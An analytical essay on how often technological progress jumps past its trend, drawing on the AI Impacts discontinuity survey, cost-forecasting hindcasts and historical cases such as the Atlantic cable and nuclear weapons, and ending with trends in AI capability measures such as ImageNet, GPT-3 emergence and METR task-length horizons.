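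An invention can therefore be missing from the list either because it caused no large jump or because the data are too sparse to show one. The series for US syphilis deaths runs from 1916 to 2015, and a jump of more than ten years would probably be visible in it. But even a large jump could go unnoticed in 32 book prices spread over more than two centuries. Sparse data are the biggest problem for old inventions. Most of the jumps in the survey came after 1800, which Grace thought might partly reflect better records.

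## How common jumps are, and how well trends predict

The survey's count of jumps depends heavily on the robustness test. AI Impacts found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress in its 38 trends, but only 14 were both large and robust.

| | All jumps over 10 years | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 (53%) | 15 (39%) | 16 (42%) | 12 (32%) |

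The 14 jumps come from ten events, because one event can break several records. The Pyramid of Djoser accounts for three jumps, since the group tracked the height of structures in three overlapping ways. The *Great Eastern* and the first non-stop Atlantic flight account for two each. The Paris Gun is a moderate jump at most when weather-balloon records are counted. Excluding it would leave nine events and 11 trends (29 per cent).

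The average trend had about a 0.1 per cent chance of a large, robust jump in any given year, or roughly 5 per cent over fifty years. This average gives every trend equal weight. Pooling the years of all the trends instead gives only about 0.02 per cent, because most of the pooled years come from stretches of thousands of years with very few data points. Though rare, these jumps accounted for 14 per cent of progress in the average trend, and 38 per cent in the trends that had at least one.

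### Why the survey gives only a loose upper bound

Most of these trends entered the survey because someone thought they might contain a jump, which can make jumps look more common than they are. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 technological trends contain a large jump. People remember dramatic cases, so they suggest 20 of those 50 but only 40 of the other 950. A third of the suggested trends then contain a jump, compared with 5 per cent of all the trends.

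Other features of the survey could make jumps look rarer than they are. Some trends covered only a short period and may have jumped outside it. Grace finished the project thinking that jumps were more common than she had expected, though still not very common. She had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that few existed, but the group later found many jumps where it had not been looking.

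The jumps were also very unevenly spread. AI Impacts distinguished features, which are desirable but not a technology's main purpose, from measures closer to that purpose. Ship size is a product feature, while the amount of cotton one person can clean in a day is a measure of product performance.

| Type of metric | Trends | Jumps over 10 years | Jumps per trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 73 | 4.6 |
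| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0.3 |
| All others | 8 | 5 | 0.6 |

Trends outside product features averaged only 0.7 jumps each. Product features had 73 jumps, but at least half of them were in ship size and building height. Seventeen of those were moderate jumps in warship size, which disappear if one fits a hyperbola.

Ten of the trends looked linear at some times and exponential at others, and all ten had jumps. Trends with a consistent shape were about half as likely to have any. Some of the clustering of jumps therefore probably reflects how hard it is to extrapolate an irregular trend.

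### Fifty technologies from a list

Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, which nobody had compiled with jumps in mind. After reading briefly about each, Sempere judged that progress had jumped in 19, might have jumped in 13 and probably had not jumped in 18. Sempere considered 12 of the jumps big, which is 24 per cent of the 50 technologies.

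This approach could include technologies with no usable data, but it relied more on personal judgement. Sempere acknowledged that someone interested in jumps might see too many of them. Even if every judgement was right, 50 is a small sample, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share is about 14 to 37 per cent.

To allow for AI Impacts' stricter standard, Sempere assumed that about a third of the big jumps would prove large and robust on closer study. That leaves about 4 technologies out of 50, or 8 per cent.

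Korzekwa thought Sempere's estimate of 8 per cent was reasonable but might be too high. The survey's 32 per cent applied only to candidates that still looked strong after some initial research. AI Impacts had already studied eight of Sempere's 50 technologies. Sempere had judged seven of them to be plausible big jumps, and three of those seven (43 per cent) had proved large and robust. That rate alone would raise Sempere's estimate to about 10 per cent. But the list included both broad fields such as robotics and narrow technologies such as condoms. A broad field contains many technologies, so it may well contain a jump even if jumps are very rare, and the rate for a single technology could be much lower.

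Sempere replied that eight cases were too few to settle the rate. If the true rate was 32 per cent, a sample of eight would contain exactly two such jumps 28 per cent of the time and exactly three 27 per cent of the time. Sempere also split the list into broad and narrow entries. Big jumps appeared in 24 per cent of each group, but medium-sized jumps appeared in 29 per cent of the broad entries and 10 per cent of the narrow ones. Sempere considered this somewhat consistent with Korzekwa's explanation. The two groups had only about 20 and 30 entries, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

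Sempere also estimated how long technologies take to jump, and the result depends heavily on when one starts counting. Among technologies that had a big jump, excluding printing, the average wait was 88 years, counted from 1750 or from the technology's beginning if that was later. That suggests a chance of roughly 1 per cent a year once a technology is prone to jumps. Counting from the first mention of each technology, and including printing, gives an average of 1,055 years, or about 0.1 per cent a year.

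If about 10 per cent of technologies are prone to large, robust jumps, and each of those has a 1 per cent chance of a jump in a given year, then a technology picked at random has about a 0.1 per cent chance a year. This matches the average in the AI Impacts survey, but partly by coincidence, because the survey's trends were selected for looking abrupt and often cover much longer periods.

### Testing forecasts of cost

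Counting jumps shows how often trends fail badly, but measuring how well they predict in general requires a hindcast, which uses earlier data to predict later values that are already known. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) does this for the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyester and Japanese beer.

They modelled cost as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of cost changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock:

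log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology getting cheaper. The shocks accumulate because an unusually large drop in cost one year lowers the starting point for every later year.

For each technology, Farmer and Lafond pretended to be in some past year, estimated μ from the previous five yearly changes and forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with what followed. If the model is right, the squared error of a forecast should grow in proportion to

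τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate μ. The τ comes from shocks after the forecast. The τ²/m comes from getting μ slightly wrong, which does more damage the further ahead one looks. The table gives the typical error as a multiple of one typical yearly shock.

| Years ahead | Error with 5 yearly changes | Error with 33 yearly changes |
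|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 5.7 |

The actual forecast errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond could match the errors by assuming that shocks partly persist, so one good year makes another more likely. They found little evidence of extreme shocks. Some trends broke, but not often or badly enough to make the forecasts useless.

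Their sample has a selection problem too, in the opposite direction from the AI Impacts survey. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to drop.

Solar modules, the panels that turn sunlight into electricity, show how such a forecast works. In 2013 they cost $0.82 per watt, and their cost had been falling by about 10 per cent a year. The central forecast for 2023 is therefore

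0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 10) ≈ $0.30 per watt

The typical yearly shock was about 15 per cent. Given 33 yearly changes on record and shocks that partly persist, the 95 per cent range for 2023 runs from $0.07 to $1.26, a factor of about 4.2 either side of the central forecast. The central forecast for 2030 is $0.15, and Farmer and Lafond gave about a 5 per cent chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

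*Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the actual cost in 2023 at about $0.26 per watt in 2020 dollars. That is about $0.23 in 2013 dollars, so the central forecast was roughly 30 per cent too high, but the actual cost was well within the forecast range. One success is weak evidence when the range is so wide, but the paper also reports that the method's forecasts of renewable energy costs have typically fallen within their 95 per cent ranges.

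The wide range also means that a technology can move far from its trend without a jump. A factor of 4.2 equals about 14 years of progress at the old rate, so ordinary shocks could have put solar modules 14 years ahead of or behind their trend by 2023. But in any single year, the range is only about three years of progress either way. A ten-year jump in one year would require a shock more than six times the typical size, which is practically impossible under the model.

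Forecasters can sometimes predict a break in a cost trend by looking at the parts of the cost. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that wind turbines had become about 4 per cent cheaper each year, while the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation, had not fallen in almost three decades. Because those other costs make up more of the total as turbines get cheaper, they expect the cost of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. For solar power, both kinds of cost have fallen by about 12 per cent a year, so they see no floor yet.

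Forecasters can also predict cost from the total amount produced so far, using a relationship known as Wright's law or an experience curve. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested this method with the same kind of hindcast, but assumed that the forecaster already knew future production, which a real forecaster would also have to predict.

### Long plateaus and sudden steps

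Studies of performance find less regular progress than studies of cost. In 2005 Sood and Tellis studied 14 technologies in four markets and found that their progress looked more like a series of steps, with long periods of little improvement in between. Gas-discharge lighting, for example, stagnated for almost 20 years and fell behind arc-discharge lighting, until a large improvement put it ahead again. Many people instead expect a technology to follow an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limit. Someone who expected this could easily have mistaken the plateau for the limit of gas-discharge lighting.

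*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) presents a forecasting model based on this pattern, called Step And Wait, and compares it with Moore's law and other smooth curves.

In 1986, Tushman and Anderson studied technological breaks in airlines, cement and minicomputers, mainly to learn how breaks affect companies. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, the evidence supported their theory that more new firms enter and more old ones leave when a break makes existing skills obsolete. The airlines had no break of that kind. Because the three industries were chosen to study the effects of breaks, they cannot show how common breaks are.

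Others doubt that performance jumps at all. Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, argued that performance improves exponentially over the long run and that nobody had demonstrated a statistically reliable jump. In a fast-moving field, an apparent jump may only reflect missing data from the years in between. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) cites earlier work by Magee and colleagues, who found strong exponential trends in 28 fields.

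Missing data may well explain some jumps, such as those of the early cotton gins, but not the 1945 jump, because no forgotten explosive filled the gap between TNT and Fat Man. A strong exponential trend also does not rule out sudden steps. If a metric stayed flat for ten years, doubled overnight, and repeated this pattern for a century, a smooth exponential curve would still account for 99 per cent of the variation in its logarithm.

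By AI Impacts' measure, this staircase contains no jumps, because no step comes ahead of the trend. So progress can come mostly in sudden steps even if advances far ahead of it are rare.

Electronic components seem to improve in steps. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) used 1.74 million product records from two distributors to track the best components on sale. It looked closely at 29 capabilities, such as the speed of memory chips, and counted any improvement of more than about 26 per cent from one year to the next as a substantial advance. Of 63 periods of substantial advance, 49 lasted only one year. In the three years starting with such an advance, the first year brought 79 per cent of the total improvement on average. That share is high partly because of the method, which required each three-year period to start with a large gain.

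M'Hamdi and Jeong then tried to predict advances in 204 capabilities between 2005 and 2023. Their simple model used only the past performance of the best products. A fuller model added 20 indicators, including competition between manufacturers and changes in the range of products on sale, but it ranked the likelihood of advances less accurately than the simple model in 15 of the 19 years. When the fuller model put the chance of an advance at 30 to 40 per cent, one followed only 10 per cent of the time. The added indicators from the catalogues therefore gave no extra warning. But the data did not include prices, sales or research in progress, which might have helped.

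Records in other fields are easier to predict in the short run than in the long run. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) analysed 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine fields, including superconductors, AI benchmarks and Formula 1 racing. Records came in bursts separated by long gaps. A new record was more likely soon after the previous one, and the longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the remaining wait tended to be. The superconductor record at ordinary pressure shows the same pattern, with a burst from 1986 to 1993 and then no new record for 33 years.

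If each attempt were an independent draw from the same pool, the hundredth would have a 1 in 100 chance of being the best so far, and a thousand attempts would produce only seven or eight records on average. Real records came faster than this, but more slowly than if every attempt had the same chance of setting a record. Yin and Wang reproduced this pattern with a model in which people sometimes try something completely new and otherwise improve the best existing solution one part at a time.

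The bursts make long-run forecasts much less reliable. If records were independent, good and bad luck would largely cancel out, and a forecast of 100 records would typically be wrong by no more than about 10. In the real data, the typical error grew roughly in proportion to the number of records, so early luck continued to matter. Yin and Wang measured time in attempts and counted small records as well as large ones, so their results do not show how often a record comes decades early.

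### Why costs are smoother than records

Costs are more predictable than record capabilities partly because most costs have many parts. In 2023, solar modules cost about $260 per kilowatt, while the rest of a solar plant cost between $300 and $900. If the modules had suddenly become free, the cost of building the plant would have fallen by only 22 to 46 per cent. That equals about two to five years of progress at the usual rate of decline, which is too little to count as even a moderate jump.

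*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, similarly argues that a jump on one AI subproblem will often not cause a jump in overall capability, because progress also depends on many other subproblems. It takes Grace's findings as evidence that a jump in AI is fairly unlikely, but says past rates could be a poor guide if the approach to AI changes enough.

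By contrast, a single success can set a record. Alcock and Brown's flight quadrupled the Atlantic speed record without changing how long the average passenger took to cross. The first atomic bombs broke the record for explosive power without making explosive energy much cheaper.

Cost data also tend to start only after a technology is in production and already useful. A hindcast on the price of plastics or television sets therefore tests whether an established product will keep getting cheaper, not whether something new is about to replace it.

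A range based on past forecast errors is a reasonable guide to the future average cost of a product already on sale. For a record that a single machine can break, a forecaster should also allow for a small chance of a result far outside that range. The surveys suggest about 0.1 per cent a year as a rough starting point, and the forecaster should raise it if a faster method is approaching a threshold.

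## What the cases share, and how long the warning lasted

A base rate of about 0.1 per cent a year gives a forecaster a starting point, but predicting which technology will jump, and when, requires signs specific to that technology. The table compares the signs that came before each event on AI Impacts' list. Lead time starts from the first sign that pointed to that particular jump, so it excludes vaguer hints such as the 1903 estimate of the energy in atoms.

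| Event | Did the headline metric bend beforehand? | Did an enabling trend near a threshold? | Theory, demonstration or plan | Lead time | Who could see the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | No | None known | Flat-topped tombs | Unknown | People near the site |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Yes, but far too little | No | Iron hulls, then an order for the ship | 4 to 5 years | The public |
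| First Atlantic cable, 1858 | No | Yes, cable length | Shorter sea cables | Over 4 years | The public |
| Second Atlantic cable, 1866 | Yes, one earlier jump | No | The first cable and the inquiry into its failure | 5 years, or 3 for the public | The inquiry, then the public |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | No | Partly, the range of guns | An earlier long-range gun | None for the public | The German army |
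| Atlantic flight, 1919 | No | Yes, aircraft range | Fast flights over land | 8½ years | Newspaper readers |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | No | No | A published design | 7 years | Engineers, then the public |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | No | Yes, the multiplication factor k | Fission | 6½ years | Physicists, then only insiders |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | No | Yes, rocket range | The V-2 | 13 years | Governments and rocket engineers |
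| 93 K superconductor, 1987 | Yes, one earlier jump | No | The 35 K ceramic | A year, or 2 to 3 months for the public | A few physicists, then the public |

Steady acceleration in the headline metric was the rarest kind of warning, and it clearly preceded only the *Great Eastern*. Even then, a forecaster who noticed it would have expected a ship less than a fifth as large. Before the second cable and the 93 K superconductor, the record had already moved, but in a separate jump. No one could have forecast any of the ten jumps by extending a smooth curve through the headline metric.

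In four cases, an enabling trend was nearing a threshold, though for nuclear weapons only people inside the project could follow it. A theory, a cruder device or a definite plan came before almost every jump. This second kind of warning looks common partly because the category is so broad and nearly every invention has some predecessor.

Without the pyramid and the gun, the longest lead times range from about a year to thirteen years, and five of the eight fall between four and seven. These figures are generous, because the right sign is easy to pick out in hindsight. Someone who treated every proposal for a Hudson bridge as a warning would have raised false alarms for decades.

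### Knowing that a jump is possible and knowing its date

People often knew that a jump was possible long before they could date it. Any working Atlantic cable or intercontinental missile had to break the speed record by a wide margin. But the V-2's range was about as consistent with a transatlantic missile in 1950 as with one in 1958. Atlantic flight was easier to date, at least to within a decade or so. The size of that jump depended on its date, because aeroplanes' speed advantage over liners grew every year. Before 1986, nobody could forecast the size or date of the jump in superconductors.

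The expected dates became firm only late, when someone had paid for a particular project or could measure the distance to a known threshold. Construction made it easy to predict when the Hudson bridge would be finished, and Fermi's measurements made it easy to predict when his reactor would go critical.

Before that stage, even a leading expert's view could be hard to interpret. *Failures in technology forecasting*, an essay on famous wrong predictions, discusses Fermi's description of a nuclear chain reaction as a "remote possibility". When someone asked for a number, Fermi said 10 per cent, much higher than most people would take the phrase to mean. A 10 per cent chance of a nuclear weapon would have justified some preparation, but the estimate didn't include a date. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky recalled that Fermi later expected useful power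 from fission to be fifty years away, if it was possible at all. Yudkowsky had not kept the source, so this is weak evidence.

Some researchers disagree about how much past trends should count once theory points to something new. In a discussion among Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, Bensinger imagined someone in 1800 who learned that new physics would one day produce bombs able to level cities. Bensinger thought even rough physics would help that person judge how destructive the bombs would be far more than the history of ships and buildings would. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, preferred to start from the past record. If one technology in twenty had caused a sudden, enormous change, Shah would begin with a 5 per cent chance and revise it on learning that the bomb relied on entirely new physics.

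The cases favor Bensinger's position on the size of the jumps. Simple physics predicted the speed of a transatlantic missile to within about a third, and the energy in atoms showed how powerful a bomb might be, while the trends in aircraft and explosives were useless for predicting either. But to predict when these weapons would arrive, a forecaster also needed a trend in range or some other enabling quantity, or news of a project.

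### Korzekwa's four patterns

After several years of research on such cases, Korzekwa suggested four patterns in how major technologies arrive:

1. The first version almost always has very little practical value.
2. Progress then speeds up.
3. Lesser-known advances come beforehand, often after a long stagnation.
4. Experts disagree about what will work until something does.

Korzekwa put the chance that at least one of these four claims is mostly wrong at roughly 50 per cent. If the claims were independent and equally reliable, each would have about an 84 per cent chance of being mostly right, since 0.84⁴ is about 0.5. But Korzekwa was less confident in the claim about progress speeding up than in most of the others, and less confident still in the one about lesser-known advances.

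The patterns are general impressions rather than the result of a count, and they come mostly from technologies that people had suggested as possible jumps. Korzekwa also left out advances that mainly needed someone rich and willing to build them, so the patterns do not cover the *Great Eastern* or most tall structures.

**Poor first versions.** The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first equipment for purifying penicillin did not make enough to save the first patient, and the first laser's spot was too faint to photograph for publication. Korzekwa attributes this to inventors improving whatever they need for the milestone and sacrificing the rest. For example, designers trying to get a bomber across the Atlantic need range and can give up the ability to carry bombs.

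Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception. Their designers needed a usable weapon quickly, in secret and from extremely scarce materials, so they solved many practical problems before testing anything. Korzekwa thought that without those pressures, they would probably have built a test device that was useless as a weapon.

A reader objected that Little Boy, the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima, was crude and still far outclassed every conventional bomb. Korzekwa accepted the point but noted that the bomb contained roughly a billion dollars' worth of enriched uranium, which was a strong reason not to proceed by trial and error. A less practical device would probably have been bigger and heavier, not much weaker. One early plutonium design would have been too long to fit in an aircraft. The first laser was about as simple as Little Boy and had at least as large a physical advantage over its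 rivals, but it was cheap to build and improve, so nobody needed the first one to be useful.

A poor first version can still cause an enormous jump in the headline metric. The first cable soon failed and the Vimy carried no paying passengers, yet each beat the previous record by the equivalent of centuries of progress at the earlier rate. A record can therefore serve as a warning of practical effects to come. Records came about twenty years before regular passenger flights across the Atlantic, eight years before a lasting cable and two years before the R-7 entered service. But the first nuclear test came three weeks before Hiroshima.

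The jumps tended to follow lesser advances. Even nuclear weapons followed at least one notable advance in conventional explosives, after decades of slow progress. Korzekwa struggled to think of a clear counterexample, but admitted that there was no clear standard for what should count as a match. The pattern gives little warning, as the Atlantic cases show. The first cable and the first non-stop flight both came during a century in which steamships cut the crossing time to a quarter, but faster steamships were no sign that either was coming.

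In several cases, experts were divided over what the technology could do. Scientists on the American bomb project gave widely varying estimates of its power, and some expected it to fail entirely. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser thought the winning design would work. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, insisted that it was suitable only for surface infections, and Korzekwa blamed doubts and misunderstandings about the drug for a ten-year delay.

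Korzekwa distinguished this kind of uncertainty from confusion. Researchers disagreed about how stable or soluble penicillin was, but they agreed that the mould made something that stopped bacteria, and they mostly knew what they didn't know. Two episodes in aviation fit this pattern less well. The teams racing to fly across the Atlantic in 1919 had nothing major to disagree about, while in 1903, as Korzekwa later acknowledged, nearly everyone seems to have been confused about flight.

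If the pattern holds, anyone who waits for experts to agree will get almost no warning. But disagreement doesn't mean a jump is near, because experts also disagree about ideas that never work. Famous failed predictions don't show how reliable experts are, either. *Failures in technology forecasting* points out that someone searching for a few striking failures would probably find them whether experts were right 1 per cent of the time or 99 per cent. Some public statements may also be insincere. Rutherford, for example, may have dismissed atomic energy partly to avoid drawing attention to it.

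### Jumps and faster growth

Some striking examples support Korzekwa's claim that progress speeds up after a major advance. The speed of Atlantic crossings doubled in about 300 years under sail, doubled in about 50 years under steam, then doubled twice in less than 40 years by air. But computer hardware improved smoothly through several changes in the underlying technology.

In the AI Impacts survey, Grace found that growth changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those 15 a change coincided with a jump. Grace concluded that a jump makes further fast progress much more likely, but warned that this was a quick observation and that the counts might be slightly off.

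The figure of 14 out of 15 shows how often a change in growth rate came with a jump, but a forecaster who has just seen a jump needs to know how often a jump comes with a change in growth rate. Of the 20 trends with at least one jump of more than ten years, 14 (70 per cent) had a change in growth rate alongside a jump. Of the 18 trends without a jump, at most one had a sharp change in growth rate. That difference is large, but it compares trends, not individual jumps. The survey found 88 jumps, and if each of the 14 trends had only one that came with faster growth, just 16 per cent of all jumps did.

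Part of the link is also arithmetic. If growth becomes ten times as fast but nobody sets a new record for two years, the next record counts as an 18-year jump even though nothing sudden happened. This hardly matters for a planner, because the apparent jump still shows that growth has changed.

Growth can also speed up without a jump. Around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, growth in the land speed record went from 1.8 mph a year to 164 mph a year, according to AI Impacts. The new records came so close together that none was ten years ahead of the long-run trend.

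A first jump is therefore a useful but unreliable warning. The pyramid of Djoser, the first nuclear weapons and the 35 K superconductor all came before much larger advances, but the *Great Eastern* remained the longest ship ever built for four decades. A first jump also doesn't show how long fast growth will last, since long pauses followed the pyramids and the copper oxides.

### Finding a smooth metric afterwards

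Critics of this kind of history argue that someone who knows what happened can always find a metric that changed smoothly, so continuity explains nothing. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises Yudkowsky's view that progress may look gradual once people know which metric to graph, but not necessarily while it is happening. In the discussion with Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky compared the argument for continuity to claiming that a coin always lands heads on "Heady" occasions, when one way to identify those occasions is to check how the coin landed.

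If an invention causes a jump in 80 per cent of the metrics someone might reasonably choose, a person who tries ten unrelated metrics still has an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one that looks smooth.

The first Atlantic cable shows how much the choice can matter. One of Korzekwa's critics argued that it had cut the delay in communication more than ten-million-fold. That figure is too high, because a ship took about nine days, or 780,000 seconds, and the signal would have had to arrive in less than 0.08 seconds. Whitehouse had measured a delay that long over only 83 miles of cable. Even a ten-second delay would have been a 78,000-fold improvement. But the Queen's greeting arrived only about 13 times as fast as it would have by ship, and a long enough message would have arrived no sooner than by ship.

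Korzekwa replied that the patterns describe what usually happens, and that nuclear weapons belong to the same class of technologies even though they broke one of the patterns, for identifiable reasons. This answer works well when exceptions are easy to recognise, as with the pattern that first versions are poor, where Korzekwa accepted a counterexample. It works less well for the pattern that lesser advances come beforehand, because almost any earlier progress could count as a match.

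Others narrow the claim. Christiano expected gradual progress only "on metrics that people care about or track", and argued that every year without a jump in batteries, solar panels or microscopes supports that expectation. AI Impacts likewise called jumps rare on "natural and desirable metrics". Both phrases exclude absurd metrics, but deciding which others qualify still takes a lot of judgement.

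AI Impacts usually chose its metrics after someone had suggested a technology, and the choice depended on what data it could find. Because the group was looking for jumps, choosing metrics this way was more likely to produce false jumps than to hide real ones.

Choosing the metric before the event largely answers the objection, because a prediction of continuity can then fail. People were following the fastest Atlantic crossings and the highest superconducting temperatures before those records jumped. The survey's 140-character message is a modern choice, but any short message would have shown a jump in 1858.

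Forecasters should also choose the enabling quantity and its threshold in advance. For transatlantic flight, anyone in 1910 could have named aircraft range and the width of the Atlantic, but nobody in 1985 could have named an equivalent for superconductors. A wrong choice can also produce a precise but meaningless date, such as 1869, when the warship curve reached infinity.

It also helps to plot a new method's progress separately before it takes the record. Grace noted that rockets seem to have been approaching the altitude and land speed records for some time. The overall record bends sharply where rockets take over, but plotting the rockets' own progress alongside it would show them catching up.

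### Warnings that reach only a few people

When only a few specialists follow a trend, it gives no warning to anyone else. As Yudkowsky pointed out, most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. Nobody told Harry Truman about the bomb project during his almost three months as US vice-president, before he became president in April 1945.

*Failures in technology forecasting* replies that the informed group was somewhat larger than Yudkowsky's account suggests. Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union had their own nuclear weapons programmes, and Soviet leaders knew about both the German and the American work. But the informed group still consisted of governments and their scientists, not the public.

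The bomb was unusual in this respect. Outsiders could see the main signs of the two cables, the *Great Eastern*, the Atlantic flight and the Hudson bridge years ahead. But people don't always believe public signs. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the AI Impacts survey, suggested in a comment on the same essay that someone should check how much each jump had surprised people at the time. The first Atlantic cable offers a rare measure of that surprise, because the company's share price more than doubled overnight when the attempt succeeded, even though the public had known about it for almost two years.

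Choosing a metric in advance would help here only if someone also published its value regularly and explained what would follow if it reached the threshold. A newspaper reader in 1913 could have followed aircraft range this way. But even if physicists had announced in 1939 that everyone should watch k, secrecy would have kept outsiders from learning how fast it was rising.

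## Smooth trends and surprises in AI so far

Outsiders can follow AI more easily than they could follow k during the bomb project, because developers and independent groups publish test scores for most new models. These scores have hardly ever jumped by the survey's standard, but the models' abilities have repeatedly surprised people who study them.

### Chess, image recognition and GPT-3

Elo ratings measure the strength of chess programs, and a player rated 120 points above an opponent should win about two-thirds of the available game points. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracks the best program at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018, using ratings from a Swedish association that plays programs against one another on standard hardware. The ratings rose along a fairly straight line, with no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. The largest jump,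 equal to four years of progress, came in 2008, when the association started using faster computers at the same time as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, appeared.

In 1997, in the middle of this smooth period, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Programs had been gaining strength steadily for years, but most people noticed only when a computer passed the best human.

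Image recognition had a much shorter record. In the annual ImageNet contest, programs label photographs, and the best error rate was 28.2 per cent in 2010 and 25.8 per cent in 2011. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet cut it to 16.4 per cent. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts that result three years ahead of the earlier trend if the error rate was falling linearly, four years ahead if it was falling exponentially, and six years ahead if its reciprocal was rising linearly. Nobody can tell which trend is right from only two earlier contests.

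A ten-year jump was impossible on the first of those scales. The error rate had fallen by 2.4 points in a year, so a program ten years ahead of that trend would have needed an error rate slightly below zero. AlexNet was also the first entrant to beat a beginner-level human benchmark, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. AlexNet convinced much of the field to switch to neural networks, an effect that a score of three to six years does not measure.

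GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, caused more argument. It is a language model, a program trained to predict the next piece of a text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) showed that GPT-3's prediction error lay close to a line drawn through the errors of much smaller models. Along that line, ten times as much computing cuts the error by about 10 per cent.

GPT-3's size was less expected. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The largest comparable model had 1.5 billion in February 2019 and 17 billion a year later, three months before GPT-3. At that rate, models would have reached GPT-3's size about eight months later than they did.

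GPT-3's abilities had improved unevenly with size. A version with 13 billion parameters got only about half of two-digit additions right, while the full model got almost all of them right and about 80 per cent of three-digit additions. The error curve had predicted how well the model would guess the next word, but not that it would be able to add. So people who called GPT-3 a continuation of the trend and people who called it a leap could both point to results in the same paper.

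### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected dozens of such cases. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness often came from the scoring. On one large collection of tests, over 92 per cent of the apparent sudden jumps appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit sum right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

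| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A steady improvement in the first column looks like a sudden new ability in the second. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's gains in arithmetic looked much less sudden.

This explains the sudden rise, but the rise still matters because someone who needs a correct sum can't use one with a wrong digit. Accuracy per digit is the enabling trend here. To use it, a forecaster would have had to measure it in advance and know how it affects the whole answer.

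Work from 2025 suggests that a model's task scores are often difficult to predict. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed attempts to predict these scores from a model's prediction error and found a close fit to a simple trend in only 39 per cent of cases. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao and colleagues trained small models repeatedly from different random starting points. Some models learned a task while others of the same size failed. The share that succeeded changed gradually with size, but anyone who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden breakthrough.

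The dispute also depends on what counts as an equal step. Lewis (2026) argued in *General capability* that AI has no scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, the way each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. A test can show that one model is better than another without showing whether the difference is large or small. This objection is stronger against AI trends than against the Atlantic speed record, because a knot was the same speed in 1850 and 1919.

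### Measuring AI by the length of tasks

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tries to provide a more meaningful scale. Its staff estimate how long a skilled person takes to do each task in a set made up mostly of software tasks, usually by timing paid professionals. For each model, they then fit a curve relating its chance of success on a task to the time a person takes. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human time is a measure of a task's difficulty, and that the model usually finishes several times faster than a person.

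METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025, and by then the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

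These figures allow a rough hindcast. The first two rows start from one hour in March 2025 and run for 20 months. The others come from Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster at METR.

| Forecast | Time horizon in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| From March 2025, doubling every 7 months | 7 hours |
| From March 2025, doubling every 4 months | 32 hours |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Over 100 hours |
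| METR's measurement, November 2026 | Up to 27 hours |

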